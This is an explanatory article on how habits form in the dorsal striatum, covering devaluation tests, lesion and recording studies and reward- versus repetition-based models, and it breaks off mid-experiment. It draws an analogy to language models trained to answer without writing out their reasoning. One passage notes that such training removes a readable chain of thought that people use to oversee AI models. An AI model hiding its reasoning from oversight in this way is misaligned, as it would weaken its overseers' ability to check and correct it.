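# Habit formation in the dorsal striatum and the training of written reasoning into fast answers

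## What is a habit, and what does it mean to store an answer instead of reasoning it out?

A habit forms when someone repeats an action in the same situation until the action starts almost by itself when that situation returns. Psychologists have studied habit formation mostly in rats and mice, and neuroscientists have traced much of it to the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain. Training can change language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in a way that at least looks similar. A model that used to write out its reasoning before answering learns to answer straight away.

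A driver whose firm has moved sets out for the new office, starts thinking about something else, and ends up outside the old one. Watson, van Wingen and de Wit (2018) use this case in *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation* to introduce what psychologists call a slip of action.

In her first week at the old office, the driver turned left at the church because she wanted to get to work and knew that was the way. This was a goal-directed action, which a person or animal chooses because of the outcome they expect and how much they value that outcome at the moment. After a few hundred mornings, seeing the church is enough to make her turn. The turn has become a habit, an action that a situation triggers through past repetition and that persists when its outcome loses value.

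She still knows where the new office is and could tell a passenger who asked, but that knowledge did not guide her turn. Watson and colleagues describe two routes to an action. One links a stimulus directly to a response, and the other, which is slower, weighs the outcome against current needs. When someone is hurried or distracted, the direct link can produce the turn before the slower route has finished.

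This meaning is narrower than the everyday one. Someone who makes coffee every morning because they want coffee is pursuing a goal, however regularly they do it. Their coffee-making is a habit in the technical sense only if they would still make it on a morning when they didn't want any.

### Two tests

A rat trained to press a lever for food looks much the same whether it is pressing to get the food or just responding to the lever. To tell the difference, experimenters change something after training and see whether the pressing changes too.

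In outcome devaluation, researchers test whether an animal still works for a food reward after they make it unwanted, either by letting the animal eat its fill of that food beforehand or by pairing the food with a toxin. *Motivational control of habits* (Eder, Mitschke and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic result with the toxin, in which rats with moderate training stopped pressing the lever, while rats with much longer training continued.

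The experimenters deliver no food during the test itself because, as Eder and colleagues put it, they want to prevent new learning. If pressing still brought food, the rat would get a mouthful of something it now dislikes and could learn on the spot to press less. Even a rat running purely on habit would slow down after enough bad mouthfuls, so the slowdown wouldn't show what had been driving the pressing before. With no food in the test, the rat has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. Pressing without reward eventually fades in any animal, so the test has to be short and needs a comparison.

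In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press a lever for a nutrition drink, flavoured with chocolate for some and vanilla for others. In the main phase, a press earned a reward only after a varying delay, 30 seconds on average. One group had two days of this phase and the other had seven. Before each test, the mice had 45 minutes of free access to a flavour. On one day it was the flavour they had worked for, and on another it was the alternative, to control for the effect of being full. They then had ten minutes with the lever and no rewards. The mice with two days of training pressed less after having their fill of their own flavour than after the alternative, while the mice with seven days pressed about equally on both days.

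The reward schedule matters as well as the number of days. Lipton, Gonzales and Citri (2019), in *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions*, explain that when rewards become available at unpredictable times, an animal has trouble clearly linking what it does to what it gets, which favours habit. When rewards depend more directly on the number of presses, the behaviour tends to stay goal-directed, even at a similar rate of pressing.

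The other standard test, contingency degradation, leaves the value of the reward alone and breaks its connection to the action. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual version, in which an animal first learns to press a lever for food, and then the same food starts arriving whether or not it presses. An animal that keeps track of what its pressing achieves will press less, while one that presses out of habit will be slower to stop. Manusky and colleagues used a harsher version, in which a drink came every 20 seconds without any pressing and each press restarted the clock, so pressing reduced the reward. The mice with longer training still pressed more, and got less to drink.

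Both definitions are operational, meaning that they rest on what the animal does in the test and not on direct observation of its motives. Experimenters identify a habit when behaviour doesn't change after the reward is devalued, but behaviour can also stay the same because the devaluation failed. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, found this problem in experiments on people. Participants who kept responding for a reward that was meant to have lost its value tended to be those for whom the devaluation had worked less well. A person who has eaten enough crisps for now may still have the goal of earning some for later. Continued responding is therefore good evidence of a habit only if there is also good evidence that the subject no longer wanted the reward.

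### The dorsal striatum

The striatum lies deep in each half of the brain, beneath the folded outer sheet called the cortex. It is the main input region of the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures that help select and start actions. The dorsal striatum is the upper part. Research on reward and drug addiction focuses more on the lower part, the ventral striatum.

In people and other primates, a band of nerve fibres divides much of the dorsal striatum into the caudate nucleus and the putamen. Rats and mice have no such clear boundary, so researchers divide the region by position. The dorsomedial striatum (DMS), nearer the midline of the brain, corresponds roughly to the caudate, and the dorsolateral striatum (DLS), further to the side, corresponds roughly to the putamen. In rodents, goal-directed action depends on the DMS and habit depends on the DLS, as researchers found by damaging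 or silencing one part or the other.

According to Lipton and colleagues, the DLS receives input mainly from areas of cortex that deal with touch and movement, while the DMS receives it mainly from association areas at the front of the brain, such as the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps judge what an outcome is worth. Each part also belongs to its own loop. As *Mechanisms of Neuroplasticity and Ethanol's Effects on Plasticity in the Striatum* describes, signals run from the cortex to the striatum, through the rest of the basal ganglia to the thalamus (a relay station in the middle of the brain), and back to the cortex. These two circuits can work side by side, so control of an action does not have to move physically from one place to another as the action becomes a habit.

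Learning changes the strength of synapses, the connections between brain cells. The strength of a synapse between a cell in the cortex and a cell in the striatum determines how strongly activity in the first cell affects the second. Dopamine, a chemical that cells in the substantia nigra of the midbrain release into the dorsal striatum, helps set that strength. According to *Cerebellar Influence on Motor Cortex Plasticity*, lasting change at these synapses requires dopamine to act together with the receptors that carry the cortex's signal. Dopamine helps weaken connections as well as strengthen them. A pulse of dopamine shortly after an action can therefore change how readily the same situation triggers the same action next time. Researchers are still studying whether the pulse reflects reward, repetition or both.

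### How a language model reaches an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over a very large number of examples. The weights normally stay fixed when people later ask the model questions.

One run through the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. The software adds that token to the text so far and runs the layers again on the slightly longer text. As Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, information within a pass moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from the last layer can reach the first layer again only as a token in the text. If a calculation has enough steps that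 each depend on the one before, it will not fit into a single pass, and the model has to write out intermediate results.

The text in which a model works through a problem before it answers is its chain of thought. Suppose someone asks for 47 × 36. With a chain of thought, the model might write:

47 × 30 = 1,410. 47 × 6 = 282. 1,410 + 282 = 1,692. The answer is 1,692.

Without one, it writes only:

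1,692.

The written version takes a few dozen forward passes. By the time the model reaches the addition, the two numbers it has to add are already in the text. In the direct version, the layers have to do whatever multiplying they do before the first piece of "1,692" appears, without writing down any intermediate result. A strong model can manage a calculation of this size either way, but on harder problems the two methods often give different answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes a riddle about something dark in the morning that gets ground and then drowned. A model answering directly said a sugar cube and made up a justification for each line. A model using a chain of thought considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean.

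Developers can change how a model answers by fine-tuning it, which means training it on more data after its main training. Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses "distillation" broadly for training on the outputs of any stronger model, and keeps "knowledge distillation" for the original technique with one specific teacher and one student.

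The teacher can also be a copy of the same model. In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) showed one copy of a model a problem along with some or all of the reasoning the model had written for it. They showed a second copy only the problem and trained it to match the first copy's predictions. For the sum, the student would learn to respond to "47 × 36" as if the lines about 1,410 and 282 were already in front of it. When this succeeds, the result is internalized reasoning, which is computation that a model once wrote out and now does inside its layers.

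### Paying once

The idea of amortization links habits to this kind of training. In accounting, amortizing a cost means spreading it over time. In the study of minds and machines, it means doing a computation during learning and storing the result, so that the learner can use it to answer later cases quickly.

Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, illustrate storing an answer with a well-known picture of black and white blotches. Most people cannot tell at first what it shows. Once they have found the dalmatian, they see it immediately whenever they look, so the brain is evidently not solving the puzzle again each time.

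People rarely face exactly the same puzzle twice, but they can reuse an answer when solving a related one. Gershman and Goodman told 146 people about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. Each officer was more likely to defect if his superior had. The participants then judged who had defected, given what they knew about the others. One of the harder questions contained an easier one as a step. People's answers to the easier question predicted their answers to the harder one when the easier question came first (a correlation of 0.28), but not significantly when it came afterwards. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster if they had already seen the easier one. The correlation is modest, but it indicates that people carried over their own answers to the easier question, so someone who had misjudged it would have carried over the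 mistake too.

Computer scientists were using the term in the same sense. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, described algorithms that do a lot of computing in advance so that they can answer a wide range of later questions quickly. A neural network gives approximate answers, but it suits this purpose well because training it once can replace much of the computation needed for each query, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains.

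"Storing an answer" can therefore mean more than one thing. A model trained only on 47 × 36 might store 1,692 and nothing else, while one trained on thousands of products might learn a quick way of multiplying that also works on pairs of numbers that weren't in its training data. Amortization covers both, and only testing on new cases will show which a model has learned.

The savings can be large. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI team, 2026) compares small models that answer questions about images. DatologyAI's own model, trained on concise examples, used about 30 tokens per answer and was right 69.1 per cent of the time. The competitor of similar size with the longest answers used 1,284 tokens and was right 70.4 per cent of the time. DatologyAI has a stake in this comparison, because its case for curating training data rests on results like this one. The team describe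 a short correct answer as deliberation that the model already did during training, and compare it to a chess expert seeing a good move at a glance. They acknowledge that "amortized inference" has a stricter meaning in statistics and that they use the term as an analogy.

A habit saves attention in a similar way. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* gives the example of someone who always runs after her morning coffee, and so does not have to decide each day whether she feels like it. A habit causes problems when circumstances change from those in which it formed, as the driver found outside her old office.

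When a language model stops writing out its reasoning, people may also lose a way to oversee it, because they can no longer read the steps. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, call chains of thought a valuable tool for overseeing AI models at present. How much this loss matters depends partly on how well the written steps reflected the model's actual computation. Kalwar and colleagues point to findings that the correctness of the steps does not always match the correctness of the final answer.

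## Which brain circuits take over when an action is repeated?

Christopher Adams first published the comparison between moderately and heavily trained rats in 1982. Later accounts usually put the training at about 100 rewarded lever presses for the first group and about 500 for the second. Somewhere between those amounts, the rats stopped adjusting their pressing to the value of the food.

No fixed number of repetitions makes a habit, though. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that rats form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses when a lever is available throughout a long session. His laboratory also trained rats that could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, nearly three times as many, those rats still pressed less once they had come to associate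 the pellets with sickness, which showed that pressing had not become a habit.

### Why the reward schedule matters

A ratio schedule rewards an animal after a certain number of presses, while an interval schedule rewards the first press after a certain time has passed. Interval schedules usually produce habits sooner.

On a ratio schedule that gives a reward once every 20 presses on average, a rat pressing 40 times a minute earns two rewards a minute, and a rat pressing 20 times a minute earns one. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after a set average time, here 30 seconds, and stays available until the next press. The average time between rewards is therefore 30 seconds plus the wait for that press. If the rat presses 40 times a minute at irregular moments, the wait averages 1.5 seconds and the rat earns about 1.90 rewards a minute. At 20 presses a minute, the wait averages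 3 seconds and the rat earns about 1.82, so halving its pressing reduces its food by less than 5 per cent.

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed that actions become habits when an animal experiences little correlation between how fast it responds and how often it gets a reward. This would explain habits formed through long training as well as those formed on interval schedules. A well-practised rat presses at such a steady rate that it rarely finds out what would happen if it pressed less. The idea is now dominant in learning theory, but Bouton knows of surprisingly few experiments testing whether it explains the habits that come with practice.

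His tone experiments give some reason to doubt it. The rats press and get food mostly while the tone is on, so pressing and food stay closely correlated. That could explain why 1,054 rewarded presses produced no habit. But the laboratory then kept the 30-second tone and let some rats earn at least one pellet every time it played, and these rats formed a habit. Other rats, with the same number of rewarded presses, earned a pellet in only half of the tones and stayed goal-directed. The laboratory later found the same difference with a 6-second tone.

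Bouton explains this by attention. When a cue always leads to food, the animal has nothing left to learn and stops paying attention to what it is doing. When the cue leads to food only half the time, each trial is still somewhat surprising, so the animal keeps paying attention. This explanation has at least one exception. When the cue was the lever itself sliding into the box, rats formed a habit whether or not every appearance led to food. A lever may be more noticeable than a tone, but Bouton says he does not fully understand the difference.

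This can be reconciled with the apparently conflicting finding that unpredictable rewards favour habit. A rat on an ordinary interval schedule can be sure of getting food at some point in the session, even though it cannot tell which press will produce it. In the usual set-up, which has no tone, the box itself can act as the cue, and the rat has always found food there.

Long training also affects some of an animal's actions differently from others. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, mice with extended training kept pressing a lever after researchers had devalued the reward, but in the same session they licked less and checked less often for food. Habits therefore belong to particular actions, and a mouse can press a lever out of habit while its other actions still respond to the reward's value.

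*Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, 2017) complicates the usual order, in which goal-directed action comes before habit. Three groups of rats trained on a schedule that made a reward available every 60 seconds on average, eleven rats for two days, eleven for eight and ten for sixteen. Only the eight-day group pressed less after eating their fill of the food they had been working for. Habit could explain the sixteen-day result, but the two-day result is unexpected so early in training. Manusky and colleagues' mice, mentioned earlier, were sensitive to devaluation after two days of their main training. Perhaps the two-day rats had learned that pressing was worth doing but not yet which food it brought. If so, insensitivity to devaluation is a sign of habit only in an animal that was once sensitive to it.

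### Damaging one region at a time

Experimenters can fairly reliably produce a habit in an animal by training it long enough on an interval schedule, and then study which parts of the brain the habit depends on. The oldest method is to damage one small region and see what the animal no longer does.

Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, compared rats with DLS damage with rats that had similar surgery without the damage. All of them learned to press a lever for sucrose on an interval schedule. The researchers then made the sucrose unpleasant for some rats in each group by pairing it with lithium chloride, which made them ill. When these rats were tested with the lever but no sucrose, the undamaged ones kept pressing, while those with DLS damage pressed less.

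This result is more convincing than most lesion results. Damage can make an animal worse at a task for many reasons, but here the damaged rats pressed less after the sucrose was devalued, while intact rats with the same training did not. Both groups had cut their sucrose drinking by a similar amount, so the difference was not due to the devaluation working better on the damaged rats. In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues added rats with damage to the DMS. Again only the rats with DLS damage pressed less, so the effect depended on which part of the dorsal striatum was damaged.

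In *The role of the dorsomedial striatum in instrumental conditioning*, Yin and colleagues (2005) found that damage to the DMS has the opposite effect. They taught rats to press two levers, each of which brought a different reward. If an experimenter devalues one reward, a rat that knows which lever brings which should press the lever for that reward less and keep pressing the other, whereas a rat that is just tired or full should press both less. Damage to the posterior DMS (the part towards the back) before training removed this sensitivity to value, as well as sensitivity to contingency degradation, where the reward no longer depends on pressing.

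These rats behave as if they have habits, and Lipton and colleagues describe DMS damage as causing habits to emerge early. But the evidence is weaker than for the DLS, because it rests on what the rats failed to do. A rat that could not remember which lever brought which reward would also fail both tests. The firmest conclusion from the experiment is that rats need the posterior DMS to use what they know about the results of their actions.

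Researchers have found a similar pair of areas in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain. In *Coordination of actions and habits in the medial prefrontal cortex of rats*, Killcross and Coutureau (2003) found that rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex ignored the reward's value, even after limited training. Rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic cortex still took the value into account after extended training. *Investigating habits*, a review, lists this experiment among several in which rats without a working infralimbic cortex remained more sensitive to the outcome of their actions.

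The table sets out the four results, with the behaviour of intact rats after the same training for comparison.

| Damaged area | Intact rats, after devaluation | Damaged rats, after devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| DLS | Keep pressing | Press less |
| Posterior DMS | Press less | Press as before |
| Infralimbic cortex | Keep pressing, after long training | Press less |
| Prelimbic cortex | Press less, after limited training | Press as before |

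Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It shows that there must be at least two processes, each able to run an action when the other cannot. The DMS result alone would not show this, because goal-directed action might be harder than habit, in which case damage almost anywhere would impair it first. But DLS damage impairs the habit and spares goal-directed control, and a single system that merely worked better or worse could not produce both results.

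The lever-pressing experiments don't show when each area is needed. Damage done before training is still there during the test, so a rat without a DLS might never have formed a habit, or might have formed one and been unable to express it. Timing matters because some areas may be needed only temporarily. Rats seem to need the prelimbic cortex while they are learning what an action brings, but not later, according to Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009) in *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*. Killcross and Coutureau describe fibres running from its upper edge to the dorsomedial striatum. The lasting change may take place there, which could explain why rats can later do without the prelimbic cortex.

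Temporary silencing avoids much of this problem. *Opposing roles for striatonigral and striatopallidal neurons in dorsolateral striatum* describes mice with an artificial receptor in the front part of the DLS, which let a drug quieten the cells there. The mice trained on a 60-second interval schedule until pressing had become a habit. Mice without the drug pressed just as much when they were full of the food pellets as when they were not. Mice that received the drug pressed less, but only when they were full of the pellets. If the drug had made them sluggish, they would have slowed down in both conditions. The mice evidently still knew that pressing produced food, and with the DLS quiet that knowledge guided their behaviour.

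### Recording from the DMS and DLS

Lipton and colleagues point out a drawback of comparing a habitual animal with a goal-directed one. An overtrained animal has done many more trials, so a difference in its brain might come from the extra experience rather than the habit.

In 2013, Christina Gremel and Rui Costa trained the same mice to press a lever for the same reward in two settings, one with a ratio schedule and the other with an interval schedule. The mice took account of the reward's value in the ratio setting but were much less affected by it in the interval setting. The researchers could therefore compare a mouse's brain activity as it made what looked like the same movement in each mode within a short time. Lipton and colleagues cite this work as part of the evidence that the dorsomedial striatum is relatively more active during goal-directed behaviour and the dorsolateral striatum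 during habits.

The experiment also suggests that forming a habit does not permanently replace deliberate action. If a mouse can switch between modes by changing rooms, it can still pursue a reward deliberately in one room after forming a habit for the same reward in another.

Other researchers followed individual animals through long training. Ann Graybiel's laboratory did much of this work, including studies by Jog and colleagues in 1999, Thorn and colleagues in 2010, and Smith and Graybiel in 2013. Electrodes in the striatum recorded individual cells firing while rats learned to run a T-shaped maze, turning left or right at the end for food. With practice, highly active cells in the DLS came to fire mostly at the start of the run and again as the rat neared the food. Fast-spiking interneurons, a different group of cells in the DLS, fired most in the middle of the run.

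Researchers call this task-bracketing. A common interpretation is that the brain has come to handle the whole run as one unit, which it starts and stops. Lipton and colleagues note that others have since recorded similar activity in rats and mice pressing levers in sequence, so the pattern does not depend on mazes. DMS activity, by contrast, stays raised throughout the run, especially early in learning, and subsides at about the time the DLS pattern appears.

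The bracketing shows up in a subset of the most active cells, but the DLS as a whole stays active between the start and end of a routine. Researchers recorded from mice with a well-practised habit of speeding up on a treadmill for a reward and found DLS activity throughout, with different cells responding to different sensations and movements. A region that helps to control a routine in detail would need to be active for all of it.

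Not all recordings show the DMS disengaging, either. Vandaele, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) found in *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training* that activity in the two regions differed earlier in training but later became more alike. If control had shifted from one region to the other, their activity should have become more different.

### What long training changes inside the DLS

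In a 2025 study of mice, researchers looked for the chemistry behind this loss of flexibility. Cells from the cortex pass signals to the striatum by releasing glutamate. Two related types of glutamate receptor, known together as mGluR1/5, help adjust the strength of this connection.

Paget-Blanc, Cavaccini and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral inflexibility through overtraining is mediated by reduced mGluR1/5 signaling capacity*, trained male mice to poke their noses into a hole for food on an interval schedule. Some mice had short training and others long, but both groups poked at similar rates by the end. Then the researchers reversed the rule, so that food came only when a mouse held back from poking. The ten mice with short training dropped from 9.4 pokes a minute to 5.2, while the eight with long training barely changed, from 10.8 to 10.4. Separate groups took the devaluation test. Mice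 with short training poked 2.2 times a minute when they were full of the food they had worked for and 6.0 times a minute otherwise. Mice with long training showed no significant drop.

The researchers estimated how strongly the receptors were signalling by measuring active Akt, a protein that cells switch on when mGluR1/5 is active, among other triggers. Under the old rule, the two groups had similar levels of active Akt in the DLS. Ten minutes after a session with the reversed rule, the DLS level in the mice with long training was about 60 per cent of that in the mice with short training. The groups did not differ in the DMS.

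Long training had therefore not worn out the receptors in general. When the reversal gave the mice something new to learn, signalling in the DLS surged in the short-trained mice but not in the overtrained ones.

Connections from the cortex to the striatum also changed. The striatum has two main kinds of output cell, which belong to a direct and an indirect pathway through the basal ganglia. Paget-Blanc and colleagues stimulated brain slices taken from the mice after the reversal, using a method that can weaken these connections. In short-trained mice, this reduced only the response of indirect-pathway cells, to 64 per cent of its starting level. In overtrained mice, it reduced only the response of direct-pathway cells, to 71 per cent.

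These are correlations, so the researchers tried to prevent the change. They reasoned that weeks of repeated stimulation make the receptors less responsive, and that temporarily blocking the receptors late in training would prevent this. After 15 sessions they fitted mice with fine tubes leading into the DLS, and after two more sessions they infused a blocking drug, MPEP, on three consecutive days. The mice kept poking at the same rate as mice that received an inactive fluid. When the rule reversed, the 15 treated mice slowed from 17.1 pokes a minute to 12.4, while the 19 untreated mice continued at about 15. The drug also prevented the changes in both kinds of output cell.

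But the treatment made no difference in the devaluation test. Treated and untreated mice both kept working for a food after eating their fill of it.

Paget-Blanc and colleagues suggest that this is because the two tests require different abilities. A mouse has to learn a new relation between poking and food to cope with a reversed rule, but it only has to connect an old relation with the food's new value to pass the devaluation test. If they are right, long training has at least two separate effects on an animal, and the change in mGluR1/5 accounts for one of them. The devaluation groups were small, with seven untreated mice and ten treated, so the test could have missed a weak effect. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the two standard tests as interchangeable. Most researchers define habit by devaluation, and the treated mice still had a habit by that definition.

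### Pathways beyond the DMS and DLS

In July 2026, researchers at Kyoto University reported that two other pathways affect habits in mice. Habits usually take so long to form that it is hard to study the same animal before and after. The team, led by Yasunori Hayashi, first trained mice to act in a goal-directed way, then gave them four more days of training designed to produce a habit, which let them follow the change within each mouse.

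Kyoto University's *Unraveling the mysteries of habit formation* describes two pathways in mice. One runs from the anterior cingulate cortex, towards the front of the brain, to the retrosplenial cortex, further back. It affects whether a behaviour becomes a habit, and its connections weaken as the habit forms. The other runs from the lateral orbitofrontal cortex to the central striatum and affects how much a mouse performs the habit once it has one. Some habitual mice kept up their old rate and others slowed down, and the ones that kept it up had stronger responses in this second pathway. By manipulating the pathways, the researchers could bring on habits or change how much the mice performed them.

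The pathway that affects whether a habit forms connects two areas of cortex and does not enter the striatum. The dorsal striatum may well be necessary for habits, as the lesion studies indicate, while other regions determine whether the brain relies on them. Forming a habit is also separate from performing it, so a mouse that responds less often may seem to be losing a habit when it is only performing it less vigorously.

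The medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the prelimbic and infralimbic areas studied in the rat lesion experiments, may matter less in some tasks. In a task designed to make responding as habitual as possible, animals formed automatic actions without it. The region's contribution probably depends on what the animal is learning and how, so a circuit identified in one task may not apply to another.

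### Sudden or gradual?

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University have evidence that control of a repeated action can shift all at once in individual mice. Most descriptions of habit formation, including many in neuroscience, assume that it shifts gradually.

*Revealing abrupt transitions from goal-directed to habitual behavior* (Wang, 2025) describes a way to train mice without keeping them thirsty. Experimenters normally keep mice thirsty so that they will work for water, but a thirsty mouse responds at every opportunity, whatever its reasons. The Johns Hopkins team instead gave the mice unlimited water at home that tasted slightly unpleasant, and let them earn plain water by responding to a particular sound. These mice learned the task as fast as thirsty mice but did it only some of the time, apparently when they wanted a better drink.

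After thousands of trials, a mouse switched abruptly, from one trial to the next, from responding to the sound only some of the time to responding every time. It then kept responding even after the researchers had devalued the water. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum (DLS) on both sides of the brain prevented this switch.

Others had missed this because, as Johns Hopkins University's *Habits form far faster than science previously thought, new research shows* explains, they had usually tested animals at one point early in training and one late, then assumed a gradual change between the two. Averaging would also hide a sudden change. If ten mice each switch overnight but on different days, the group average climbs smoothly. The word "faster" in the university's title could mislead, because the switch itself was quick but the mice had been practising for thousands of trials by then.

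The team also recorded activity in the DMS and DLS during the switch. Outcome-related signals fell abruptly in the DLS on the trial when the mouse's behaviour changed, and in the DMS a few trials later. Responses to the sound did not change in either region.

### Is "transfer" the right word?

The standard summary of this research, given in Bouton's review, is that control passes from the DMS and prelimbic cortex to the DLS and infralimbic cortex as a habit develops. This describes well which region an animal's behaviour depends on. Early in training, damage to the DMS changes an animal's response to devaluation the most, but late in training damage to the DLS has the largest effect.

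The DLS is at work from the start, so the evidence is against a literal "transfer" in which the DMS does the work first and then passes what it has learned to an idle DLS. In the study that used an artificial receptor to silence the DLS, mice also needed the front part of the DLS to consolidate a lever press they had only just learned. And before the sudden switch that the Johns Hopkins team recorded, the DLS was carrying signals about outcomes, which in the simple account are handled by the DMS.

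Goal-directed control remains available after a habit forms. Silencing the DLS in a habitual animal restores goal-directed behaviour without retraining, so the animal must have kept what it knew about the action and its outcome. Lipton and colleagues also describe experiments in which damaging or silencing the DLS early in training made animals learn faster. This is consistent with the DLS and DMS already competing at that stage, since disabling the DLS should have made no difference if only the DMS mattered.

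Both regions learn in parallel, and practice changes which has more influence over the action. "Competition" is therefore a better word than "transfer", though still imperfect, since Lipton and colleagues think the two regions can also cooperate.

It is much less clear what decides the competition. The Wang abstract proposes that a higher-level process chooses between the two kinds of control, because both regions changed so abruptly and so close together. The timing makes this a reasonable inference, but nobody has yet shown where the process is. Johns Hopkins University reports that the team has a new grant to look for it. One candidate is the cingulate pathway that the Kyoto researchers found, since its connections weaken as a habit forms and manipulating the circuits could bring on habits. The two teams used different tasks, and finding out whether they have been studying the same thing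 would require recordings from that pathway during a sudden switch.

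## Is a habit taught by reward or by repetition?

The dorsolateral striatum (DLS) has to learn which action goes with which situation before it can compete for control of an action. Dopamine helps set the strength of the connections that store these pairings, so what the DLS learns depends partly on what makes dopamine cells fire. On one account, a habit is a stored value, a number for how well an action has been rewarded in the past, and dopamine signals rewards that are better or worse than expected. On the other, a habit is a tendency that grows each time the animal repeats an action in the same situation, whether or not the action is rewarded.

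### A stored value

Suppose a rat keeps a running estimate, Q, of the reward that a lever press brings. After each press it gets a reward, r, and the difference between r and Q is the reward prediction error. The rat then moves its estimate by a fraction α of that error, where α is the learning rate:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

If a pellet is worth 1, α is 0.1 and Q starts at 0, the first pellet raises Q to 0.1 and the second raises it to 0.19. After 30 rewarded presses Q is about 0.96, and the next pellet produces an error of about 0.04.

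Many dopamine cells behave roughly this way. Those in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain that supplies the ventral striatum with dopamine, fire strongly when a reward is unexpected. Once a cue reliably precedes the reward, they fire at the cue instead, because it is now the first sign of the reward. Bogacz (2020), in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, counts this theory among the great successes of computational neuroscience.

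A stored value is insensitive to devaluation because Q is a single number that reflects how good the results of pressing were, but not that they were pellets. If an experimenter pairs the pellets with illness in another cage, the rat isn't pressing the lever, so no error changes Q. When the rat returns to the lever, Q is still 0.96. In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan published an influential version of this account, in which the stored values work alongside a separate system that plans ahead.

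### A tendency to repeat

In 2019, Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed that habits need no values at all, and Bogacz built their idea into a model of the basal ganglia. Here H measures how strongly a situation predicts an action, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each time the animal takes the action, H changes like this:

H ← H + α(1 − H)

The equation has no reward term. The part in brackets is the action prediction error, the difference between 1, which represents the action the animal took, and how strongly the situation predicted that action. For any action the animal could have taken but didn't, H shrinks by the fraction α.

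With α at 0.1 and H starting at 0, H is about 0.65 after 10 repetitions and about 0.96 after 30. By then the action prediction error has fallen from 1 to about 0.04, so further repetition teaches the animal very little.

An animal acting on H alone would ignore devaluation because H never included the food's value. Real animals respond to devaluation early in training, so the model also needs a goal-directed system. In Bogacz's version, this system learns from reward prediction errors, whereas in the 2005 theory those errors train the habits. The more certain a system's output is, the more it influences the action.

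Bogacz simulated an experiment in which rats had earned either 120 or 360 rewards before devaluation. After devaluation, the simulated animal responded more strongly if it had been trained for 360 trials rather than 120. With practice, its actions had become so consistent that the habit system's uncertainty about which action to take was fairly low.

The equation for H has no term for the reward schedule, so it can't by itself explain why interval schedules produce habits more easily than ratio schedules do. Bogacz proposes that the schedule affects the goal-directed system. In the model, this system treats reward as proportional to how fast the animal presses, which is correct on a ratio schedule but wrong on an interval schedule. Its predictions are therefore less accurate and less certain on an interval schedule, which gives the habit more influence.

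Some analyses of behaviour also favour repetition. The modelling in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* indicated that habits grew only through repetition, and that their strength varied with the number of past repetitions. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes a similar bias towards repetition, which does not depend directly on past rewards. But people and animals mostly repeat what has been rewarded, so it is hard to separate the effects of reward and repetition by looking at choices alone.

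### Where the predictions differ

The two equations are identical as long as every press earns a pellet worth 1, but they give different results when the reward changes. The table covers 30 rewarded presses by a rat, followed by 10 unrewarded ones.

| | Stored value (Q) | Tendency to repeat (H) |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 rewarded presses | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| After 30 rewarded presses | 0.96 | 0.96 |
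| After 10 further presses without reward | 0.33 | 0.99 |

Each unrewarded press weakens the stored value and strengthens the tendency to repeat. Rats eventually stop pressing when the food stops, so on the repetition account something other than the habit has to stop them. In Bogacz's model, the goal-directed system stops them by learning that pressing no longer brings food and beginning to favour other actions. The habit strength, H, falls only once the animal is doing something else. Bogacz also simulated a choice between two actions and swapped which one was correct after 150 trials. The old habit kept strengthening for about 20 trials after the swap.

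The accounts also predict different dopamine signals. A reward three times as large should produce a larger reward prediction error when it first arrives, but should leave the action prediction error unchanged. If a new cue calls for a familiar action, the action prediction error should rise, because the new cue does not yet predict that action. The dopamine burst that signals expected reward should be smaller at the new cue, because the animal has not yet learned to associate that cue with reward.

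Bogacz had an anatomical reason to expect action prediction errors. The ventral tegmental area, known for its reward signals, has no major connections to the DLS. The DLS gets its dopamine from the substantia nigra, where fewer cells signal reward prediction errors and many respond to movement. Bogacz predicted that these cells would respond most to movements that were not yet habitual, and noted in 2020 that no one had systematically tested this.

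### Dopamine in the tail of the striatum

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for the signal in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. They trained thirsty mice to start each trial by poking their noses into a central port, which set off a half-second burst of overlapping tones, mostly high or mostly low. One kind of sound meant that water was available at the left port, and the other meant that it was available at the right port.

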